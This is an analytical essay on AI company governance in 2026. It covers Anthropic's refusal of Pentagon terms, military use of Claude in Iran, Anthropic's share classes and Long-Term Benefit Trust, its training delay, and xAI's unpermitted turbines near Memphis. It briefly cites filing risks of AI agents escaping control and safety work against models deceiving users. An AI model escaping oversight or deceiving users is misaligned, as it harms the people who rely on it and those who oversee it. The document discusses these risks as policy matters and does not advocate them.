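Anthropic's business kept growing. By the time it confidentially filed draft listing documents, its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion and investors valued it at about $965 billion, according to Particle News. Government lawyers cited the higher valuation as evidence that the company had not suffered, and Lin replied that her injunction had restored its position. Both may be partly right. The injunction came within a month, and demand for Claude was rising quickly anyway, so these figures can't show what the refusal cost Anthropic or whether it attracted customers.

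In its listing documents, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said it might face investigations, lose government contracts or see officials treat its employees' visa applications less favourably. It still expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking about AI policy.

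Anthropic also warns in the documents of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute however the courts decide, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But because the risk is disclosed, anyone who buys the shares has agreed to own a company that may give up revenue in this way, which answers part of Friedman's objection.

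### OpenAI's deal and the staff who backed a rival

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The deal puts OpenAI's models on the military's classified network, according to Tom's Hardware. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and any other supplier would have to accept lawful use as the standard unless he made an exception.

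Within hours Amodei wrote to his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater", and that much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public was lies. The message leaked on 4 March. The next day Amodei apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He added that OpenAI had since called the announcement of its deal confusing.

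A reasonable argument for signing is that the military was going to use some company's AI anyway, and a supplier that stays can build in safeguards and advise on what its models do badly. Anthropic had made much the same argument for its own military work. But a supplier has little bargaining power if it promises to stay whatever happens.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on 13 March, acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology's dangers.

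*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that staff with shares would push their companies towards growth. The employees who signed the brief instead helped a competitor in its dispute with the Pentagon, whose business at least one of their employers had just won. But signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and they had an interest of their own, since the government could treat their companies the same way.

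### Claude's other military work

Anthropic gave up a contract and risked billions of dollars to keep two limits. That is better evidence of its values than any published list, for the same reason that the shop in Onora O'Neill's example earns trust by taking back socks. But it is evidence only about those two limits. The company may also have expected to gain something, such as the loyalty of researchers who joined because of its views on safety.

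Despite its refusal, Anthropic does not oppose military work. Amodei wrote that he was proud of Claude's use in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it switched to other models, so troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". In April, Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills, for defensive work. Lin noted press reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

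The combat operations were in Iran, where the United States and Israel went to war on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the military still had Claude in its systems. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helped choose targets, reportedly ran Claude at the time.

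Newsweek reported in November that one strike had killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. None of these accounts establishes that Claude helped select the school.

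If it did, the military may not have broken either of Anthropic's limits, because neither forbids using Claude to suggest targets to a person who makes the final decision. Amodei's answer is also plausible, since Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and would have to ask the department what its model did.

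## Anthropic's stock market listing and its training delay

Anthropic was still a private company when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so Dario Amodei had no public share price to worry about. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model in order to work on safety first. Shareholders who disliked the decision could do little about it, because the company had arranged its voting rights before the listing so that they would not have control.

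### Five classes of share

Anthropic describes the arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for prospective investors. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
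| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary holders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
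| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes most of the board, with an exception for one seat | No |

The founders' majority doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but could give away 98% and still control the Class F share. Donating shares may not mean giving up the votes attached to them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have irrevocably handed their votes to Amodei.

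Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. The main exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes divide the same way as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

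Amazon and Google have money at stake in Anthropic but no votes, though they can influence the company in other ways. Both supply its computing power, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money a delayed model would put at risk. Anthropic's managers presumably can.

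Employees can vote on limited matters but lose that right if they leave for a rival. They have more say than workers at most companies, and may have considerable power when they side with the founders.

### Who speaks for customers and communities?

No class of Anthropic stock is reserved for customers or communities. Customers can buy Class A shares like anyone else, but the founders will outvote them. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $75 billion at the valuation expected in October, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may do communities a great deal of good, but these shares will not give them a vote.

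Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted the trustees to be independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members in late October were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. A fifth seat was empty.

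The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious reason to favour its investors. But the people they are supposed to protect did not choose them and can't remove them. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's description (quoted in loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

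The trustees' powers are also indirect. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) cites the filing to show that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can give advice and choose directors, who oversee the managers who decide what to release and what to charge. If Anthropic doubled its prices and a small firm that had built its product on Claude faced ruin, the trustees could tell the directors that this was unfair, but to go further they would have to start replacing directors.

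Before the listing, the company's charter required it to notify the trust ahead of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Early notice is valuable because directors can't stop something they learn about afterwards, but it helps only if the trust's directors can win a vote.

### The seventh seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The table compares the arrangement loops found in the charter before the listing with the one Ortutay describes for the listed company.

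| Who fills the seat | Before the listing | After |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trustees, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | 0 | 1 |
| Holders of common stock | 2 | 3, with the founders' 50.1% deciding |
| Holders of preferred stock | 1 | 0 |

Four seats is a majority, so the trustees' majority depends on the one seat that needs consent. The trustees nominate that director but need the nominating committee's agreement to appoint or remove anyone in the seat, and the founders will probably control the committee. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors if they disagree with them.

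If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the board could split evenly, with the three directors whom the trustees alone choose voting against release and the three whom the founders choose voting for it. The seventh director would then decide. If that director sided with the founders, the trustees couldn't replace them without asking a committee that the founders control. The founders couldn't fill the seat without the trustees' nomination either. Because each side can block the other's candidate, the arrangement favours people whom both can tolerate and perhaps also leaving things as they are.

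Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because the trust has so much power over its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The trust's power over the board has therefore helped a founder join the committee that limits that power.

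Under the old arrangement, the trust had less control in practice than the rules allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat by 7 October. During that time the board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in an online review whether the trust really elected a majority and answered "Kinda" (Kingston). The trustees were slow to use their power to appoint a majority, which the founders had not taken away.

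### The override, before and after

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says that a large enough majority of stockholders could originally overrule the trust by changing its terms without the trustees' consent, and calls this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. The required majority would grow over time, because the trust was an experiment at first and would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

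Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter call the provision a kill switch and think it makes Anthropic a better model than OpenAI. The provision would give owners a way to stop guardians like those at Ben & Jerry's. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as the trust's main defect. If stockholders can abolish the trust, the trustees may never dare to do anything stockholders would strongly dislike.

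Both readings are right about the mechanism, because the override protects investors from careful trustees as well as reckless ones. How much it weakens the trust depends on the size of the majority needed to use it, which outsiders could not judge well while the trust agreement was secret. The agreement was still unpublished on 7 October, when loops searched the company's charter and found no override. Anthropic released the trust agreement and a separate founders' agreement with its filing later that month.

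The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. Outside investors are in a much weaker position than before. They have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they cannot win even a simple majority unless the founders agree with them or are split.

This answers the worry that investors would abolish the trust to raise their profits. It also removes what Fried and Reiter liked about the old structure, since investors can no longer protect themselves from trustees who do something drastic and would depend on the founders and staff being willing to protect them.

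The result is mixed for customers and communities. Employees at OpenAI got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff now have a formal role in a similar dispute. The founders need their support to remove trustees, so a workforce that cared about safety could protect cautious trustees by refusing. But staff who own shares gain when the company grows quickly. If they and the founders agreed that the trustees were costing them too much, people outside the company would lose their only representatives.

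Anthropic says it wants to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and trustees can be wrong. The filing also provides for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who doesn't support the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's broad public benefit purpose.

### The listing

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. In October, investors had expected the listing to value the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, $81 billion would buy only a little over 5% of the company.

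The new shareholders bought into a business with very large bills. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about eleven times what it raised. The founders' votes protect them from shareholders, but the company still has to pay its suppliers. A company can make such commitments only if it expects its revenue to keep growing fast, and AI companies have usually achieved that growth with new models.

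### Six weeks

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, the first stage of training, on its next model in November but would now wait at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

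Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. One hundred people working full-time on those projects for six weeks would contribute nearly twelve person-years of work.

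The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter. If the delay pushed all of its growth back by six weeks, revenue in any quarter would be about a sixth lower, or $2.7 billion on the third quarter's $17 billion. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because customers can keep buying the current models. Some customers also lose out, because they would have gained from a better model sooner.

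Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. Investors may have thought that tighter security made a ruinous accident or lawsuit less likely. They may also have considered a six-week delay too short to matter, or have been reacting to something else that day. The rise makes it harder to treat the delay as a sacrifice. Amodei announced the delay while AI safety advocates, once Anthropic's closest allies, were increasingly criticizing the company, so even a manager who cared only about the share price might have done the same.

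The safety benefit may be small too. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks. A small effect is plausible when research inside the company continues and its rivals don't stop.

However, postponement was only part of Amodei's aim. If the extra work makes the next model much harder to steal or less likely to deceive its users, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure these benefits, and nobody will be able to judge them until Anthropic shows what it did with the time.

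Amodei does not think one company can slow the field. In the same essay he called for mandatory testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. He also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

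A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. He also thought it played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. On 30 November, Anthropic did slightly more on its own than he had expected.

### Free from investors, answerable to whom?

Supporters of the structure can cite the delay as an example of what it is for. Eleven days after selling $81 billion of stock, Anthropic's managers held back a product for the sake of people who don't own shares, and no activist investor could threaten their jobs over it. Salesforce's managers lacked that protection in 2023. The public benefit corporation statute would probably also protect the Anthropic managers' decision in court, and the buyers of the stock had been told the terms.

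Founder control doesn't always leave other shareholders worse off. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that giving founders extra votes improves performance, because the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can insist on those votes.

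The critics' best argument is that the same votes would protect the founders if they decided to hurry. The delay was a decision about strategy, over which the trustees have no authority. It is some evidence of what Amodei wanted in November 2026, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have made him wait if he had wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's agreement with two states at least requires its directors to ignore profit on questions of safety, while Anthropic's directors only have to balance profit against other interests.

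The founders also have personal reasons to hurry. Each owns shares that would have been worth about $21 billion at the expected valuation, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%. Their faith in their own work may be a greater danger than money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley can come to believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity, without asking how anyone would measure that. Seven people who founded a company together and have run it for years may share the same blind spots. Trustees with four secure seats might correct the founders, but shareholders with real power would not necessarily do so, since most would presumably want faster growth.

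Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. If he is right, the trustees, who represent the public, will have their full power only after the present managers are gone. That may be too late to be of much use if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, as many people at AI companies expect.

### What investors learn and the public doesn't

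Anthropic's filing has about 240,000 words, of which 69,800 are about risks, including catastrophes, lost jobs and AI agents that escape control. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that these harms appear only as risks to Anthropic (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The filing describes a worker losing her job to Claude as a risk to the company's reputation or a reason for new regulation, but doesn't include an estimate of what she loses.

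He gives the example of people who come to depend too much on AI. The filing mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. Yet a study of Polish doctors found that their skills had declined after they relied on an algorithm, which could harm their patients even if nobody sued the maker.

In the prospectus's defence, it exists to inform people who are about to risk their money, and securities law decides most of what goes in it. Anthropic was franker than it had to be on some points. It warned, for instance, that no single insurer might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). That warning matters even more to the public than to investors. A shareholder can't lose more than her shares, and can protect herself by owning other investments. If the damage exceeded what Anthropic and its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest.

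Early in November the company amended the filing to add text on AI safety, which was also addressed to investors. Chakravorti wants public benefit corporations like Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". It would describe how the company's products could harm people other than investors and which safeguards have worked, including who checks an AI system's output and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He says that Anthropic's existing disclosures under Delaware law describe its efforts but not their results. He and Oxfam maintain a register of 103 AI risks that could provide a starting point. He has an interest in the register being used, but that doesn't weaken his main point.

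Gadinis is more hopeful about the listing itself. Analysts and shareholders will ask a public company many more questions than a private one, and it will want to answer them to win investors' trust. Neighbours and customers can read the answers too, though they will learn most about subjects that affect the share price.

### A safety committee required by law

Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The trust had appointed both to the board. They have experience running large, heavily regulated organisations, though neither is an AI researcher. OpenAI has a stronger committee, which can halt a release, because two attorneys general insisted on it.

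The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require a safety committee on the board. Such a law would cover companies that have never had to negotiate with an attorney general, and it would prevent boards from dissolving committees they found inconvenient. It would also put rivals under the same obligation, which both Amodei and OpenAI want new rules to do.

A law that only required the committee to exist would achieve little. Whoever controls the board would normally choose the members, so Anthropic could probably comply with the committee it has. In an ordinary company, the members would also still owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. To protect anyone else, the law would need to specify whose safety the members are responsible for and let them stop a release on safety grounds.

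They would also need a way to find out what is going on, which OpenAI's committee lacked during the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, especially if they reported to the committee as well as to managers. Lawmakers could go further and reserve a seat for someone chosen by a public body. Customers and communities would then have a representative whom Anthropic's founders and employees could not overrule by voting their shares.

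## Data centres in Memphis and elsewhere: the claims of neighbours

People who live beside a data centre have no seat on the board of the company that runs it. They rely on permits, public hearings and courts for protection, all of which take time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The company has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and expanded across the state line into Mississippi.

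### Turbines first, permits later

xAI opened that data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024 in a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. Rather than wait for a large enough grid connection, it brought in gas turbines. As many as 35 of them ran for months without pollution controls, as Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, reports.

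In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines and required the best available pollution controls by September, but images showed 24 turbines on the site (Belanger, 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). xAI told WREG, a local television station, that the plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The company later said it had taken all the temporary turbines out of service.

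By then xAI was building a second power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2, a larger data centre just over the state line in Memphis. According to NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI vice president wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan on 25 July 2025. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines needed no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The first three turbines were on site by 1 August.

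| Date | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 |
| January 2026 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |

The first three figures come from the complaint. The May figure comes from the state regulator, as reported in Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*, and the June figure comes from court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

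xAI can fairly say that it asked the responsible agency and got a clear answer. That excuse became weaker on 15 January 2026, when the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the kind of exemption Mississippi had applied. xAI then more than doubled the number of turbines.

In March, Mississippi issued a permit for a permanent plant on the same site. xAI plans to use the temporary turbines until that plant is ready in early 2027, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

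### What is known about the air

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members near the plant, estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. A plant that could emit 250 tons a year normally counts as a major source and needs a federal permit before construction. The estimate also includes 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, an article in Tom's Hardware, gives a later estimate of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde.

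These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the turbines could emit, and nobody has published measurements of their actual emissions. According to the complaint, the 14 smallest turbines have catalytic equipment that cuts nitrogen oxides, while the other 13 rely on water injection. Those 13 provide 313 of the plant's 495 megawatts, so about 63% of its capacity lacks the catalytic equipment.

The turbines stand half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs. About 39% of residents in Southaven and more than half in neighbouring Horn Lake are Black. Ozone in the area already exceeded the federal limit. The asthma charity AAFA (2025) told Shelby County that Black children in Tennessee go to hospital with asthma more often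 than white children do.

Evidence of harm from the turbines themselves is thin. The city of Memphis tested the air around Colossus 1 in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but the tests covered only two days and left out ozone. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, mentions credible reports of more hospital admissions linked to poor air, though a rise could have other causes in a city with so much asthma and industry. The high asthma rates predate xAI, so they are not evidence of harm from its turbines, but they do mean that any extra pollution affects people who are more vulnerable to it.

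### The lawsuit

The federal Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when regulators don't. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, and in May it asked a judge to stop the turbines until they had permits and better controls. xAI replied that the turbines were mobile, but the NAACP pointed out that each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

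The federal government joined the case on xAI's side. A Defense Department official called the operation of Grok, xAI's model, "a matter of paramount national security" and said that it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that a shutdown would badly disrupt the state's economy.

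Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it. Four days later, the Justice Department filed a new claim asking her to declare that it could end the suit. On 30 October she refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court. She has not yet found that xAI broke the law, and Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) mentions no schedule for the next stage.

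If xAI loses, it could owe up to $124,426 a day for each violation. That may be less than the cost of waiting. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion. If such a data centre loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $7 million, and a court would have to find about 57 violations a day for the penalties to match that. A company that considered only money might well run the turbines first and deal with the legal challenge later.

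### Costs that fall outside the bargain

Economists call the turbines' pollution an externality, a harm or benefit to someone who took no part in the transaction that caused it. Externalities can be good, as when a data centre's builders fill local restaurants. In either case, the buyer and seller have no financial reason to take the effect into account.

Customer trust does little to protect neighbours, because they are not customers and have no contract with the company. A Grok user in Chicago gets faster service if xAI starts its turbines six months early, but does not breathe the exhaust.

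Neighbours also can't leave as easily as customers can. The complaint describes a couple who live about five and a half miles from the turbines, one of whom has been in hospital with breathing problems. They have talked about giving up a house that has been in the family for more than 20 years. The buyer would breathe the same air, and the couple would get less money if the plant has lowered the house's value.

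A large business customer could use its bargaining power on the neighbours' behalf. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, according to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*. By then xAI had said that only permitted turbines remained there, so Claude probably never ran on the site's unpermitted ones. But Anthropic's money goes to a company that was adding turbines without permits at Southaven. Anthropic could have made pollution controls at both sites a condition of the deal. It has shown it is willing to lose a customer over a principle, but a supplier of scarce computing power may be harder to give up.

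### Compensation and consent

Compensation can make up for a loss that neighbours never consented to. Consent means that the people affected agreed beforehand and were free to refuse, whereas a neighbour may receive a cheque for a harm she would have refused.

Memphis offers some compensation by reserving a quarter of the property tax it collects from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles of the site. The money could pay for housing repairs or parks, but the city makes no distinction between a healthy household and one with an asthmatic child. Southaven, which is in another state, gets none of it.

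The Clean Air Act lawsuit wouldn't compensate anyone either, because the penalties go to the US Treasury. Residents would have a better chance of payment from a separate class action over noise and falling home values, described in Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the class action's claims.

Requiring every neighbour's consent is impractical for large projects, since one household could block a hospital or demand a fortune to allow it. Permits are the usual substitute. One purpose of the Clean Air Act's permit programme is to let the public take an informed part in the decision before construction starts. When xAI ran turbines without a permit, neighbours lost that opportunity as well as the pollution controls that come with a permit.

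The hearings that did take place gave residents little power. In December 2025, Shelby County's Air Pollution Control Board heard an appeal against the Colossus 1 permit. The Memphis Flyer reports that hundreds of people attended, but only six from each side were invited to speak, with the opponents drawn at random. The board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal.

Mississippi held a hearing in Southaven in February 2026 on the permit for xAI's natural gas plant. Its regulators voted on the permit three weeks later in Jackson, about 200 miles away, on the day of a primary election, according to Parameter's *Mississippi Greenlights xAI Natural Gas Plant Amid Local Resistance and Legal Threats*. People in south Memphis had even less say, because they live downwind of the plant but can't vote for the officials who approved it.

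xAI's defenders can reply that Mississippi's elected government consented for its people. Reeves says the company's $20 billion investment will create thousands of jobs. A state may reasonably accept some local harm for that, but it is easier for a majority to accept when the harm falls half a mile from somebody else's house. A limit on pollution at the nearest homes, which is a floor in the sense used earlier, would protect those residents however the vote went.

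### What the companies promised in 2026

AI companies began making broader promises to neighbours early in 2026, mostly about electricity prices. Microsoft published five commitments on 13 January, OpenAI followed within days, and Anthropic did so in February. In March, seven companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House.

| Pledge | Electricity | Other promises | Who can check |
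|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving it | Return more water than it uses, train local workers, seek no cuts in local property tax | Utility regulators and tax offices; Microsoft itself reports on water |
| OpenAI | Pay its own way, so that its sites don't raise local prices | A separate plan for each site | Depends on the plan |
| Anthropic | Pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and cover the price rises they cause | Cut power use when demand peaks | Regulators for upgrades; price effects depend on estimates |
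| White House pledge | Build or buy new power and pay for grid upgrades | Hire locally | The pledge has no penalty for breaking it |

Microsoft's list is the broadest, and its tax promise is the easiest to test, since a town will know whether the company asked for a discount. Anthropic's promise to cover price rises goes further than paying for wires. But it depends on an estimate of what prices would have been without the data centre, and the company would benefit from a low estimate of the rise.

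Anthropic repeated this pledge when it announced the Colossus deal, according to Blockport's *Anthropic Secures 220,000+ Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX Site*. The February pledge was firm only for data centres built for Anthropic's own use. For existing sites where it rents space, such as Colossus 1, the company had said it was exploring what to do.

It is too early to judge these promises from household bills, because new power lines and plants take years to build. In Memphis, xAI had earlier promised to build a plant to recycle waste water for cooling, but E&E News reports that Musk delayed the work, so Colossus 1 still draws on the city's drinking water.

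The electricity pledges can also conflict with clean air. A company that brings its own power protects other customers from higher bills, and Reeves credits xAI with doing that. But xAI did it with the turbines that its neighbours are suing over. If a pledge covers only prices, a company can keep it by generating power in a way that harms its neighbours' health.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

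A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If serving it costs an extra $100 million a year, the figure falls to about 9.2 cents. If it costs an extra $400 million, the figure rises to about 11.7 cents. The break-even point is $200 million, so the effect on bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for any that must be added.

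Findings differ partly because studies cover different places and periods. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew, which is consistent with a grid that had spare capacity.

The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., found the opposite when supply was tight. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, which cost $14.7 billion for 2025–26. The monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centres. This is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. Some of the expected data centres may never open, in which case customers will have paid to meet demand that didn't arise.

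Virginia has more data centres than any other state. In 2024 its legislature's audit commission found that data centres were paying their full share of costs under existing rates. But it estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. New demand can make the whole system more expensive even when today's costs are divided fairly.

Past averages are a poor guide to the next few years, at least where demand is growing faster than supply. Special rates that make large users pay for new capacity, even if they leave early, address most of the problem. But they don't stop wholesale prices from rising for everyone when a large new buyer enters the market.

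### Building and refusing

Data centres can bring an area a lot of money while needing few public services. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, say theirs bring in $26 of tax for every dollar the county spends on them, which has helped keep homeowners' taxes down. When a company pays to strengthen the grid, other customers may also get a more reliable electricity supply. People far away benefit from the AI models too, including many who never pay for them.

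Data centres bring in less tax revenue where governments have granted them exemptions. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state $928 million in one year. The state's auditors found that a typical data centre needs up to 1,500 workers at the height of construction but employs only about 50 once it opens. A town that expects thousands of permanent jobs will probably be disappointed, although the tax revenue may be worth having even without them.

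Some cities have decided that data centres don't offer them enough. Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected one in December 2025, and Madison, Wisconsin, paused new ones for a year in January 2026. Such refusals give residents the power to say no, which consent requires, and improve the bargaining position of towns still negotiating. They may also send a project to a poorer place with weaker rules.

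In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide pause on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in Jay, a town that wanted the investment. The pause would have overridden Jay's wishes, much as Mississippi overrode neighbours' objections when it issued its permit.

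## Workers with shares and workers without: OpenAI staff and data labellers

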